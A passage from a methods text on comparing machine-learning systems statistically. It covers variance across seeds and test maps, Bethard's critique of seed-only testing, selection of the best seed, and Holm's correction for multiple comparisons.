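Here y is the result of one game and μ is the overall mean. The combined effect allows for agents from some seeds finding particular maps easier than other agents do. With n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r evaluations, the variance of the mean score is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_map/n_m + σ²_seed×map/(n_s n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_m n_r).

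For the agent without memory, the estimated variances are 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for the combination of seed and map, and 0.1313 for noise. Over 30 seeds, the agent succeeded in 58.9 per cent of games, with a 95 per cent interval of 55.9 to 61.7. That interval applies to these 64 maps. Including the variance between maps widens it to roughly 51 to 67, and with unlimited seeds it would still be about ±7.4 points.

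When both agents are tested on the same maps, the map effect cancels out of the comparison. But the difference between the agents still varies from map to map, which adds uncertainty to any claim about new maps. An interval of ±5 points for the difference on new maps would take 178 seeds, compared with 21 for the fixed set. Adding maps would give the same precision with far less compute.

A crossed analysis can estimate the variance due to a factor only if that factor varied. With one training set, it can separate the effect of seeds from that of test cases, but it cannot estimate the effect of drawing different training data. Williams notes that several independent training sets are ideal but hard to get from limited real data, and that resampling one dataset reintroduces dependence.

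### Is varying only the seed too narrow?

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard objects to the whole approach of testing over seeds. An architecture can produce a large family of models, one for every combination of learning rate, regularisation, seed and other settings. He argues that varying only the seed samples a "small biased slice" of that family. Of 85 papers on language processing, he found 24 that compared models this way. To compare two families, he would sample all the settings. To compare the best model from each, he would tune the seed along with the other settings and then resample the test set.

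The objection is valid for claims that one architecture is better than another. A learner that wins at one learning rate may lose at another, and running more seeds at the first rate won't reveal this. Bouthillier and colleagues' measurements of tuning variance also support Bethard.

But a test over seeds is valid for the narrower question of which learner does better with these settings and data when only the seed varies. A team that will retrain with fixed settings needs that answer. Bethard himself accepts varying only the seed when there is nothing else to vary, and considers it safe for measuring how sensitive a learner is to its seed.

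When researchers sample the whole family, the result depends on the ranges of settings they choose. A wide range of learning rates includes many that nobody would use, and it penalises an architecture that needs careful tuning even if its users always tune it. A better way to broaden the claim is to make the search for settings part of the learner and repeat it in each run, with the seed also controlling the search. The result then covers tuning as people do it in practice, but the experiment takes much more compute.

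### Choosing the best seed, and making many comparisons

Bethard's advice to tune the seed works only if some seeds produce better models. With Jordan's fully trained classifier, the best of ten runs would score about 0.23 points above average on the test images used to choose it, but only about 0.01 points above on new images. For BERT-Large, choosing a seed could bring a real gain. Changing other settings can also undo that gain. In *The FID Lottery*, tuning one generation setting moved eight of the 25 training seeds by at least five places in the ranking. A researcher who chooses among ten seeds should make the choice on validation data, treat it as part of the learner and repeat all ten training runs for each score in the significance test.

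Comparing many learners creates another kind of selection. Testing all 45 pairs of ten identical learners at the 0.05 level would give about two false positives on average. *Holm's correction* keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 per cent and is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

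Reveron-Fonseca corrected his p-values for three planned comparisons, including one he never ran. The agent with memory beat a memoryless agent that knew the time by 3.3 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.041. He still rejected his hypothesis because he had decided before starting to require a lead of at least 15 points.

Corrections like this account for the number of tests but not for the data the tests share. If we evaluate ten learners on one test set, its unusual cases affect every comparison, and a stricter threshold for seed noise doesn't remove their influence. Bouthillier and colleagues note that in a competition with hundreds of entrants, a different test set might have produced a slightly different ranking. They recommend highlighting the best-scoring method and every other method within the significance bounds.
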